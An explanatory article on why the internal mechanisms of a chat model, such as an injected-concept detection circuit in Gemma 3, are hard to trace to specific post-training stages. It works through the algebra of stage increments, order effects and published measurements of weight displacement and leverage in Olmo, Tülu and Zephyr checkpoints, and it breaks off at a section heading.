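# Tracing a chat model's internal mechanisms to the stages of an undisclosed post-training recipe

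## What happens between a base model and a chat model, and what do outsiders see of it?

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained to answer questions and follow instructions. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. The base model is the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that the developer releases as the end of pretraining. Post-training then turns the base model into the chat model, which developers may label "instruct", "it", "chat" or "thinking". Post-training usually runs in several stages, each a continuous piece of training with its own data and objective. The recipe is the full description of those stages: their order, data, loss functions, teacher models, settings and merges. Many developers let anyone download both models, but few publish the whole recipe or the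 stage checkpoints (the weights at the end of each stage). Researchers can therefore often show that post-training changed something inside a chat model without knowing which stage changed it.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The researchers added a vector representing a concept, such as "bread", to the model's internal activity while it processed a prompt, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At a low injection strength, the chat model reported one in 10.8% of trials with an injection and in none without. The base model reported one in roughly 40% of trials, with or without an injection. The paper traced the chat model's ability to a circuit in which one group of features responds to the injection and suppresses a second group, which otherwise pushes the model to answer "No".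 The base model lacks this circuit.

Google released no checkpoints between Gemma's base and chat models, so the stage-by-stage evidence comes from a different model, Olmo 3.1 32B from the Allen Institute for AI, which has a checkpoint after each stage. Its false alarms stayed high after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, and fell to about zero after the second, direct preference optimization. A small run of preference optimization on Gemma's own base model also produced above-chance detection. Preference training is therefore a plausible but unproven source of the Gemma circuit. The Olmo comparison measured rates of right and wrong answers but did not trace a circuit, and the small run shows only that such training can produce detection in Gemma, not that Google's training did. Results from one model also can't safely be assumed to hold for another. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026)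 found that supervised fine-tuning narrowed the variety of outputs more than preference optimization did in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but less in the 13-billion-parameter version.

### The stages

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model is trained on prompts paired with example responses written by people or other models. At each position in the response, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the example's next token, and gradient descent changes the weights to raise that probability. Every example is treated as a response to imitate, so the training signal doesn't mark any response as worse than another. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an SFT set that includes synthetic examples with long thinking traces, used to train the "Think" version of the model, which reasons at length before it answers.

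Preference optimization supplies the missing contrast. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, each prompt comes with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. Training compares the model with a frozen reference model, normally a copy of itself from the start of the stage, and minimizes

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ] )

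Here π is the probability that the current model gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability under the reference model. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls whenever the gap between the two responses widens, even if both become less likely. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model trained on about 200,000 such pairs, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

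Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs prompts but no example responses. The model writes its own attempts, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known solution or by running tests on code. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, samples several attempts at each prompt, then makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The same Olmo model trained on about 105,000 prompts at this stage. Because the model writes its own training text, RLVR can only reinforce what the model could already write at least occasionally after earlier training.

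Distillation trains a student model on the output of a teacher model. If the teacher supplies finished responses, the loss is the same as in SFT, so a single stage can be called both SFT and distillation. For example, the SFT data for the conversational version of Olmo 3 include responses from several OpenAI models. A teacher can also supply its probabilities for every possible next token, and the student then learns to match the whole distribution. This provides more information per token because it includes alternatives that were likely but not chosen. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher provides the target probabilities at each token.

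Model merging arithmetically combines the weights of several trained models with the same architecture, most simply by averaging them. It uses no data or training signal, and it can produce weights that no training run passed through. Some developers merge separately trained specialist models. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) list this kind of merging alongside distillation and reinforcement learning as a route to open reasoning models, and warn that two checkpoints may differ in several respects at once.

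The order of the stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and then RLVR, while Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage.

A base model may already have been trained on a good deal of chat-like text before the first official stage of post-training, because many developers end pretraining with mid-training, a shorter phase on selected data that can include such text. Olmo 3's mid-training covers 100 billion tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and thinking traces to prepare the model for post-training. The 32-billion-parameter base model is also already a merge of two parallel runs of this phase.

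### Looking inside a model

Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token of its input. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the tools for studying activations.

The simplest method is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as its sentiment, from the model's activations. Even if a probe succeeds, the model may not use that property, because information left over from earlier processing can remain in the activations without affecting any later step.

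A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector of activations, h, as a weighted sum of a few of them. In its standard form, training minimizes the average of

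‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the dictionary, z the list of weights on its entries, and λ the strength of a penalty that pushes most of those weights to zero. The dictionary is a trained approximation and can mislead. Fine-tuning may rotate the direction for a concept that both models represent, and current dictionary methods cannot tell that apart from a concept the chat model has newly acquired. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis in need of further tests.

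To learn whether a feature does anything, a researcher has to change it and watch the output. Ablation removes it, for example by subtracting from the activations whatever lies along its direction. Activation patching replaces the activations of a chosen part of the model with reference values, usually from a run on an altered prompt. The effect of the part is

M(original run) − M(patched run)

where M is a score for the behaviour, such as the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. If the behaviour weakens when the part is gone, the part was necessary for it on those prompts. If the behaviour survives when a researcher overwrites everything else, the part is sufficient. Few circuits are at once small, necessary and sufficient. A failed ablation is also weak evidence that a part is idle, because another pathway may carry the same information.

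A component or direction found inside a model counts as a mechanism only after researchers have intervened on it and shown that it produces a behaviour. That test covers a single set of weights, so it does not show how training produced the mechanism.

### What developers release

What an outsider can learn about that history depends first on which weights the developer has released. Some developers release only the chat weights. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has no released base model. A researcher can establish that a mechanism exists in such a model, but has no earlier version to compare it with to see whether post-training played any part in it.

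Gemma 3 is available as both a base model and a chat model, so outsiders can compare the two models' weights, activations or features. Any such comparison, called a base-to-chat difference, covers all of post-training, however many stages it had.

Olmo 3 is the fullest kind of release because the Allen Institute published the checkpoints and data for each stage, along with the training code. Researchers can therefore measure a stage increment, the change between the checkpoints before and after one stage. The institute also trained RL-Zero, a variant made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO first.

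*Beyond Surface Alignment* notes that most releases, including Llama 3, have no intermediate checkpoints. The list of public checkpoint chains that *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) assembled in autumn 2026 consists of several sizes of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, the related Tülu models, and Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face built on Mistral's base model. All but Zephyr come from the Allen Institute. Apertus adds another source, but most of what anyone can observe directly about the stages still reflects one laboratory's practices.

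The names of published checkpoints can also be misleading about which training stages a model went through. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the SFT run for Olmo 3's conversational model started from the SFT checkpoint of the Think model. The names in the release suggest that it started from the base model, and *Answering in the User's Variety* lists the 7-billion-parameter chain that way. Subtracting the base weights from the conversational SFT weights therefore gives the combined changes from two stages, the first of which trained the model on long reasoning traces.

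### Three meanings of "this stage caused it"

A researcher who has the checkpoints and writes that DPO caused a mechanism could be making a claim about its origin, strength or removal, and evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

A mechanism originated in a stage if it was absent before the stage and present after it. Testing this means running the same measurement on consecutive checkpoints, as the Olmo comparison did when it located the first reliable detection of injected concepts at DPO. Absence is hard to establish. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed OLMo 2 7B through its four public checkpoints with a probe for information that the model had to keep track of in its prompt. Accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off, while failures to recall the information fell from 194 to 58 in 400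 attempts. The paper explicitly and rightly declines to conclude that SFT created the representation, because the base model's score was already high and SFT may only have made an existing representation easier to read. Similarly, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that directions for backtracking, which is abandoning a line of reasoning and trying another, already exist in base models, and that post-training mainly reshapes and uses them.

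A claim about strength is that a stage made a mechanism act more or less than before, wherever the mechanism came from. In Gemma 3 27B, post-training seems to have both created a mechanism and weakened its effect. The chat model has a detection circuit that the base model lacks, yet ablating the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials. The researchers think post-training also taught the model to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial hides much of its ability to detect. The two released checkpoints can't show whether the same stage created the circuit and taught the denial.

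A claim about removal says that without the stage the final model would not have had the mechanism. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, give this an exact form. Let θ be the final weights, and let θ₋ₛ be the weights that training would have reached had it skipped every update in stage S and carried out all the others. For a measure of behaviour γ on an input x, the effect of the stage is

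τ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₋ₛ)

Only the first term is observable in the released model. Finding the second requires retraining without the stage, or estimating what retraining would give. The definition needs an extra decision for RLVR, because a model that had skipped SFT would write different attempts and so train on different text.

Ablating a component of a finished model shows that the model now depends on it, but not that the component's formation gave the model the ability. Barez and colleagues make this point with induction heads, attention components that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. To support the stronger conclusion, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. They found that the ability then appeared earlier in training, and even in one-layer models that otherwise never acquire it.

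Detection of injected concepts did not depend on SFT, the first post-training stage in the Olmo recipe. When *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* skipped SFT and applied DPO directly to the base model, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for the official DPO checkpoint. It is harder to say whether detection depended on DPO. The released 32-billion-parameter chain has no model that went straight from SFT to reinforcement learning, so nobody can check whether the last stage would have produced the ability without DPO.

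*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares models trained for that purpose along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Every path begins with SFT because it teaches the model to answer with an option number, a format that the later stages and the evaluation rely on. Skipping SFT would have eliminated the measured preferences even if SFT had not shaped them. So if removing a stage has a large effect, that stage may have built the mechanism, or it may only have provided something a later stage needed.

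## Why can one base-to-chat difference not be divided among the stages?

A researcher who has the base and chat weights of a model such as Gemma 3 27B can subtract one set from the other, weight by weight. The result is exact, but many different histories are compatible with it. Write θ₀ for the base weights, θ_K for the chat weights after K stages, and d₁, d₂, …, d_K for the stage increments. Then

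θ_K − θ₀ = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K

The left side is one known vector, and the right side is the sum of K unknown vectors, each with as many entries as the model has weights. With two stages, d₁ can be any vector, because d₂ = (θ_K − θ₀) − d₁ always makes up the rest. With K stages, all but one of the increments can be chosen freely. Measuring the endpoints more precisely doesn't help, since the equation already holds exactly. Knowing the size of each increment would narrow the choice, but with billions of dimensions, a huge number of combinations of vectors with those sizes would still add up to the same total. Outsiders often don't know K either, and some chat-style training may have taken place before the base release, in which case the subtraction would miss it.

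The argument also applies beyond weights, to any measurement m that a researcher can repeat on every checkpoint, such as the activation of a feature on a fixed text or the rate at which a model detects injected concepts. The total change in m is the sum of its changes over the K stages, so measuring only the base and chat models again gives one known total and leaves K unknown changes.

### Two recipes for the same chat model

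Suppose a model has only two weights, both 0 in the base model. In recipe A, SFT changes them by (+3, +1) and DPO then changes them by (−1, +1). In recipe B, SFT changes them by (+1, +2) and DPO then changes them by (+1, 0). Both recipes produce the same final model, (2, 2), so no test of that model could show which recipe was used. Yet DPO reversed a third of SFT's change to the first weight in recipe A and added to that change in recipe B.

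Suppose the strength of some behaviour equals the product of the two weights. It is 0 in the base model and 4 in the chat model. Under recipe A, it reaches 3 after SFT and 4 after DPO, so SFT seems to account for three quarters of the increase. Under recipe B, it reaches 2 after SFT and 4 after DPO, so each stage seems to account for half.

If the developer published the checkpoint between the stages, anyone could see which recipe was the real one. That would settle the increments, but not how much of the behaviour each stage contributed. Keep recipe A's increments fixed and add them in the opposite order. DPO's increment alone takes the weights to (−1, +1), where the product is −1, and adding SFT's increment then raises the product to 4. SFT therefore contributes 3 if counted first and 5 if counted last, while DPO contributes 1 if counted last and −1 if counted first. Multiplying out the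 product shows where the discrepancy comes from:

(3 − 1)(1 + 1) = 3·1 + (−1)·1 + [3·1 + (−1)·1] = 3 − 1 + 2

SFT's increment gives 3 by itself and DPO's gives −1. The remaining 2 comes from the terms in brackets, which multiply one stage's change by the other's, and whichever stage is counted last gets all of it. Such terms are common in neural networks because each layer's output passes through the weights of the next, so changes in different layers multiply each other. If the behaviour were the sum of the two weights, there would be no such terms and each stage would have a unique share.

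One way to force a single answer is to average over all the counting orders, as the Shapley value does in cooperative game theory. This gives SFT 4 and DPO 0. The answer is unique because of the averaging rule, and half of the average comes from an order of training that never happened. The average also gives DPO no credit even though the strength rose from 3 to 4 during DPO.

### Why a stage's effect depends on where it starts

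Counting DPO first also assumes that DPO would have changed the weights by (−1, +1) if it had started from the base model. Training follows the slope of the loss at the current weights, so starting from the base model would generally have produced a different change.

Two small training steps are enough to show this. Let L_A and L_B be the losses on two sets of training data, A and B. The gradient g_A lists the slope of L_A with respect to each weight at the starting point θ₀. The Hessian H_A is the matrix of second derivatives of L_A at θ₀, which gives how fast each slope changes as each weight changes. The gradient g_B and Hessian H_B are defined the same way for L_B, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

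A plain gradient step on A moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ − ηg_A. At this new point the gradient of L_B is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. A step on B from there ends at

θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

Taking the steps in the opposite order gives

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

The terms in η cancel when one endpoint is subtracted from the other, which leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

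with an error that shrinks like η³. The expression in brackets is known as a Lie bracket or commutator. It is zero only if each step's effect on the other's gradient is the same.

For example, suppose two weights w₁ and w₂ start at 0, with L_A = −w₁ and L_B = −w₁w₂. A step on B at the start changes neither weight, because both slopes of L_B are zero there, so B followed by A ends at (η, 0). If the step on A comes first, it moves w₁ to η, which gives L_B a nonzero slope in w₂, and the step on B then ends at (η, η²). The formula gives exactly this difference, (0, η²).

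Reinforcement learning can have the same problem as training on B in this example, since it has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw a milder form of this in *ACLArena* when they tried using reinforcement learning alone to teach Qwen3-8B-Base, an open base model from Alibaba, to use a search tool. Badly formatted outputs became more common, and more responses ran past the length limit. They therefore used SFT to teach the tool's format before applying reinforcement learning.

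A better SFT checkpoint isn't necessarily a better starting point for reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave several SFT checkpoints identical reinforcement learning and found that the stronger ones could end up significantly behind the weaker ones. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between SFT data, which often come from other sources, and the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning. Reweighting the SFT loss to correct for the mismatch improved results after reinforcement learning by up to 30 percentage points on a competition mathematics test that allowed eight attempts per problem. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes from such findings that the effect of reinforcement learning can't be cleanly separated from the model's state when it begins.

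### How well the formula predicts order effects

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used the formula to predict which order of two training sources would give the lower loss on a third set of data. With one step per source, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time for SFT and 98.9% for DPO, compared with 50% for guessing. With 20 steps per source, accuracy fell to 73.1% and 72.2%. In separate trials on ordinary text with a Llama model, accuracy was 65.3% at 50 steps. Most of the language-model experiments trained only two weight matrices in the final layer, about 1–2% of the parameters. Real post-training stages usually change far more of the model over many more steps, so these results support the formula as a local description but provide little evidence that it holds for a whole stage.

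Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, compared the predicted and measured sizes of the gap between the two endpoints. They trained small add-on matrices on seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. When they used the same batches of data for both the prediction and the training steps, the median ratio of measured to predicted gap was 1.002. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the corresponding ratio was 1.56, well outside the range of 0.9 to 1.1 they had set in advance. They suspect that rounding error at very small step sizes caused the discrepancy.

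The prediction also failed on new data. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko computed the bracket on one sample and trained in both orders on another. The cosine between the predicted and actual directions of the gap, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, had a median of 0.043, compared with 0.9987 on shared data. Forecasts of the effect on the loss were worse than always predicting no effect. More than half of the cases needed step sizes outside the planned range, which invalidated the planned overall analysis, but the cases within the range failed too. So even an outsider who knew what kind of data each stage used could not reliably calculate the order effect from a fresh sample of that data.

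The formula also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas developers generally train language models with optimizers such as AdamW, which keep running averages of past gradients. An early gradient therefore influences many later steps, while a late one influences few. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculated that over a typical window of 16 steps, a gradient's influence on the endpoint falls from 0.815 in the first position to 0.100 in the last. The terms in η then no longer cancel, and the gap between the two orders is generally proportional to η instead of η², which makes it much larger than the formula gives when the learning rate is small.

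Two models can differ in their weights without differing in their test scores. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 761 SFT runs on skills from competition mathematics. The largest effect of swapping the order in which two skills were trained was 6.2 percentage points, but repeating the comparison twice gave +1.0 and −1.5. For two of the six pairs of skills, the better order changed between independent runs. Order effects this small are hard to distinguish from chance, at least when the training sets cover the same subject and agree with each other.

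The same team also split one set of problems into halves whose answers followed incompatible but equally correct conventions. Training on one half after the other, instead of mixing them, changed how often the model used each convention by 27 and 44 percentage points in two tests, against 0.5 points when the conventions matched. It had no detectable effect on accuracy. Post-training stages can also disagree, for example if the SFT examples are long and the preference data favour short answers. The last stage may then largely determine which style the chat model uses, and comparing the base and chat models would not reveal how strongly an earlier stage had taught the other style.

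Training order can also affect scores when the tasks differ. In *Does the Order of Fine-tuning Matter and Why?* (2024), Chen, Li and colleagues trained CodeBERT, an early model for programming tasks, on every ordering of two, three or four tasks. Depending on the order, performance on the final task rose by up to 6% or fell by up to 4%.

### A peak and a collapse between the endpoints

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a longer sequence of tasks and tested it along the way. The tasks were, in order, mathematics, answering questions with a search tool, e-commerce customer service, and following precise instructions. One test was NQ (Natural Questions), a set of factual questions that the model answers by searching a copy of Wikipedia. They also trained a separate model on each task directly from the base model, so the effect of the same kind of training can be compared from two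 starting points.

| Training task | NQ score after this task in the sequence | Change in the sequence | Change when training starts from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.3 | – | – |
| Mathematics | 22.0 | +8.7 | +8.7 |
| Search | 45.2 | +23.2 | +36.6 |
| E-commerce | 14.6 | −30.6 | +6.0 |
| Instruction following | 33.5 | +18.9 | +13.1 |

The search score was 20.2 points higher at the end of training than at the start, but that difference combines large gains and losses from several stages. The score had reached 45.2 before e-commerce training brought it almost back to where it began, and instruction training then recovered more than half of the loss without any search data. The endpoints are even more misleading for mathematics. The score on AIME 2026, a competition mathematics test, rose from 6.5 to 25.8 after mathematics training, fell to 6.0 after e-commerce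 training and ended at 10.2, a net gain of under 4 points.

E-commerce training raised the NQ score by 6.0 points when applied to the base model but lowered it by 30.6 points when applied after search training. It therefore has no single effect on search ability, even with the same developer, data and base model. The four changes from the base model add up to 64.4 points, more than three times the gain from the full sequence. As with the product of two weights, the result depends mostly on how the stages combine.

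The table gives NQ scores only for the end of each of the four tasks, but the sequence has six stages. Mathematics and instruction following each used reinforcement learning alone, while search and e-commerce each used SFT and then reinforcement learning. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether SFT or reinforcement learning caused the e-commerce collapse.

Another of the team's tests suggests that SFT caused most of the overwriting. They took text written by the mathematics checkpoint and measured how often later checkpoints ranked the same next token first. On science questions, at positions where the mathematics checkpoint had been unsure, agreement was 73.7% after search training, fell to 69.4% after e-commerce SFT, and stayed there after e-commerce reinforcement learning. But the text did not involve search, so the cause of the NQ collapse remains uncertain.

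Wang and colleagues studied one base model and one order of tasks, so other orders might not show the same collapse. But one case is enough to show that a modest difference between the starting and final models can hide large changes in opposite directions.

### Could extra assumptions make the split unique?

Mathematicians often solve problems with too many unknowns by assuming that the answer has a simple structure. This might work here too, because training rarely changes weights at random. Four such assumptions are worth testing.

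Assuming that each stage's changes were sparse, meaning that it changed only a few weights, would not determine the split. In the two-weight example, the total (2, 2) could be (2, 0) from SFT and (0, 2) from DPO, or the reverse, and both splits are equally sparse. If the total contains m changed weights and no weight changed in both stages, there are 2^m ways to assign the changes to two stages. Allowing overlaps adds more possible splits, and a weight that one stage raised and the other lowered by the same amount doesn't appear in the total at all. To make the split unique, we would also need a list of the weights each stage could change, and the lists could not overlap. A developer who froze different layers in different stages could provide such lists, but the released weights don't contain them.

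The weights of each layer form matrices, and a matrix has low rank if all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. Even if each stage added a low-rank matrix, a researcher who knew the ranks could not tell which patterns came from which stage. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the sum of two rank-one matrices, one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and the other with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). It is also the sum of the rank-one matrices with rows (½, ½), (½, ½) and rows (½, −½), (−½, ½). To separate the stages, the researcher would need to know each stage's patterns in advance, and those patterns would have to be distinct.

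The patterns are hard to estimate from the base model. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that the main gradient directions for a task typically moved measurably within 16 to 80 training steps. They also found that the number of directions accounting for 90% of the variation in gradients from a mixture of tasks grew from 23 to 169 as the sample grew from 32 to 256 batches, with no sign of levelling off. These results describe gradients at one point in training rather than the increments of whole stages, so those increments could still be low-rank.

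The difference can have a unique split in one case, when one stage made a low-rank change and the other a sparse one, under conditions known from robust principal component analysis. Roughly, the low-rank change must be spread over many entries and the sparse change must be scattered. A researcher would still need evidence that the stages made changes of these forms, because a clean split into two parts would not by itself show that each part came from one stage.

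**Orthogonal stages.** Assuming that the stages changed the weights in perpendicular directions does not by itself make the split unique, because many pairs of perpendicular vectors have the same sum. For example, (2, 2) is the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and also of (2.4, 0.8) and (−0.4, 1.2). In general, the possible first increments form a sphere that has the total as its diameter. The assumption has some direct support from Wang and colleagues, who isolated the changes that reinforcement learning made for each of their four tasks and found them almost at right angles, with cosines within 0.004 of zero. But it rules out few plausible splits, because unrelated directions in a space of billions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. It would make the split unique only if the researcher also knew a separate set of directions for each stage and could project the total onto each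 set.

Even if two stages change the weights in perpendicular directions, the effects of those changes can interact strongly. Suppose a behaviour depends on the product of two weights that both start at 0. If one stage adds 2 to the first weight and another adds 2 to the second, the product is 0 after either change alone and 4 after both, so the whole behaviour comes from the combination.

Even if the developer disclosed the training data for every stage, the data alone would not determine the change each stage made. That change also depends on the starting weights, loss, learning rate, optimizer and batch order, and on the attempts sampled during reinforcement learning. A researcher who knew all of these and had enough computing power could repeat the training and save a checkpoint after every stage. The split would then be unique, but it would come from rerunning the recipe, not from the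 base-to-chat difference.

Under favourable conditions, the order of training can sometimes be recovered from less information. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) used the Lie bracket to identify which of two models came from which order of training, and was correct in 92% of cases. The test needed both data sources and both finished models, each trained for a single plain gradient step per source, and the trace faded with further training. An outsider studying a released chat model has only one finished model, usually trained for thousands of steps.

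Zhang and colleagues define a stage's effect by comparing the final model with one that skipped the stage. They also developed a way to estimate this effect without retraining, using a linear approximation to trace each of the stage's updates through all later updates. This requires the recorded path of the weights, the optimizer's internal state and the training settings. The bound on the estimate's error grows exponentially with the number of steps after the start of the stage, so early stages are the hardest to assess. When they trained an image classifier on photographs of faces in three stages, the correlation between the estimates and actual retraining was 0.84 for the last stage and 0.55 for the first. For a language model trained to detect toxic comments, the correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. The method can work well for a developer who kept complete records, but a release with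 only base and chat weights includes none of these records.

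## How much of the weight change does each stage make, and does size show importance?

When a developer publishes the checkpoints between stages, anyone can subtract them and measure each increment. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, did this for Olmo 3, Tülu 3, Zephyr and OLMo 2, using two quantities. The first is relative displacement, which is the size of a change compared with the size of the weights it started from. If θ₀ is the checkpoint before a stage and Δ is the stage's increment,

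relative displacement = ‖Δ‖ / ‖θ₀‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Two weight changes of the same size can affect a model's output very differently, because changes in some directions in weight space strongly affect the output while changes in others barely affect it. Shiromani's second quantity, leverage, measures this by comparing the effect of a stage's change with that of random changes of the same size.

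The calculation starts at the checkpoint before the stage and uses about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chats, mathematics and code. At each position in the text, it finds how fast the logit of every possible next token (the raw score behind its probability) changes as the weights begin to move along Δ. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so only the spread of these rates matters. If the weights move a fraction α of the way along Δ, then

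KL ≈ (α²/2) · Var(r)

where r stands for the rates, the variance weights each token by its current probability, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Averaging over positions and dividing by the squared displacement gives the output change per unit of weight change:

c(Δ) = ½ · mean Var(r) / (relative displacement)²

leverage = c(Δ) / mean c(random direction)

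A leverage of 1 means that the stage's change affects the output no more than a random change of the same size. A leverage of 1,000 means that it produces 1,000 times the KL of that random change. Because KL grows with the square of the change's size, a random change would need to be about 32 times larger to have the same effect.

| Model | Stage | Relative displacement | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
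| Olmo 3 7B Think | SFT | 0.150 | 5.4 |
| | DPO | 0.00038 | 3,304 |
| | RLVR | 0.00081 | 410 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | SFT | 0.162 | 5.7 |
| | DPO | 0.00088 | 6,165 |
| | RLVR | 0.00108 | 665 |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero (five runs) | RLVR from the base model | 0.00064–0.00151 | 388–1,508 |
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT | 0.026 | – |
| | DPO | 0.00084 | 22,570 |
| | RLVR | 0.00071 | 621 |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | 0.00140 | 378 |
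| OLMo 2 1B | DPO | 0.00085 | 1,452 |
| | RLVR | 0.00053 | 563 |

SFT changed the weights much more than DPO or RLVR did in both families where the table allows a comparison. SFT's change was about 390 times as large as DPO's in Olmo 3 Think and about 30 times as large in Tülu 3. The figure of 0.15 is specific to Olmo 3, since SFT moved the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by only 0.039. The figure for Olmo 3 Instruct covers both the Think and the Instruct SFT runs.

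*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found the same pattern in a controlled experiment on EvoLM-4B, a small research model. SFT on mathematics changed the model's weights much more than the reinforcement learning that followed.

### What a base-to-chat weight comparison mostly shows

Suppose that SFT moves the weights by 0.15 and DPO then moves them by 0.00085 at a right angle to the first change. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the total is

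0.15² + 0.00085² = 0.0225 + 0.0000007

and DPO supplies about 0.003% of it. This illustration mixes models, since 0.15 comes from Olmo 3 7B and 0.00085 from OLMo 2 1B. With both figures from the same model, DPO's share would be about 0.0006% in Olmo 3 Think and 0.1% in Tülu 3.

The right angle between the SFT and DPO changes makes little difference to the conclusion. If DPO had moved the weights in exactly the same direction as SFT, the total change would have been 0.15085, only 0.6% longer than SFT's change alone.

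If the recipe resembled these, a researcher who subtracts a base model from a chat model and looks for the layers or weights that changed most will therefore mostly see changes from SFT. This seriously limits the method's use for finding where a mechanism originated. For example, Olmo 3.1 32B first detected injected concepts reliably at the DPO stage. If DPO moved that model's weights about as far as it moved the smaller models' weights, its contribution would be hard to see in a ranking by size.

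### Small changes with large effects

Multiplying each stage's leverage by its squared displacement does not reliably give its share of the chat model's behaviour. Each leverage is relative to random changes at a different starting checkpoint, and checkpoints differ in how sensitive they are to them. In OLMo 2 1B, this sensitivity was 1.68 times as high after DPO as before it. The formula is also an approximation that holds only for small changes. For two released models whose weights had moved by 0.12 and 0.16, the actual KL was 1.2 to 2.1 times the approximate value.

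An average over ordinary text can also miss a mechanism that matters only on certain prompts. Even on Shiromani's mixed text, 1% of the positions accounted for between 11% and 44% of the measured effect of the released increments.

Measuring one behaviour at every checkpoint is safer than judging a stage's importance by the size of its weight change. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how assigned personas affected a model's responses. In Olmo 3, SFT changed these effects by 0.892 of their previous size and DPO by 0.868, although DPO's weight change was hundreds of times smaller in the 7-billion-parameter models that Shiromani measured. Much of the DPO change strengthened the existing pattern. Multiplying all the earlier effects by a single number removed 73% of the squared error from assuming no change. DPO was thus about as important as SFT for the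 strength of these effects, but this does not show that DPO originated them.

The last stage can matter too. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) ran the same questions through successive Tülu and OLMo checkpoints, with and without cues that bias the answer, and found that the final reinforcement learning stage (RLVR) strengthened the effect of the cues. The paper also shows that the size of a stage can vary widely within one model family. RLVR changed the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 by only 0.000016 of their norm, 45 times less than in the 8-billion-parameter version.

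An even smaller change can greatly improve a test score. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers that control a change to a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters. The model then scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match this score. Shiromani found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model already solved 83% of a sample of GSM8K problems when given four worked examples, so training may largely have made an existing ability easier to use, rather than storing a new one in the 13 numbers.

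The size of a weight change also doesn't reliably predict what a model loses. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained small image classifiers on a new task and measured how much they forgot of an old one. Forgetting occurred after some small weight changes but not after some large ones. Three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task explained 96%.

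### Could size or leverage identify a hidden stage?

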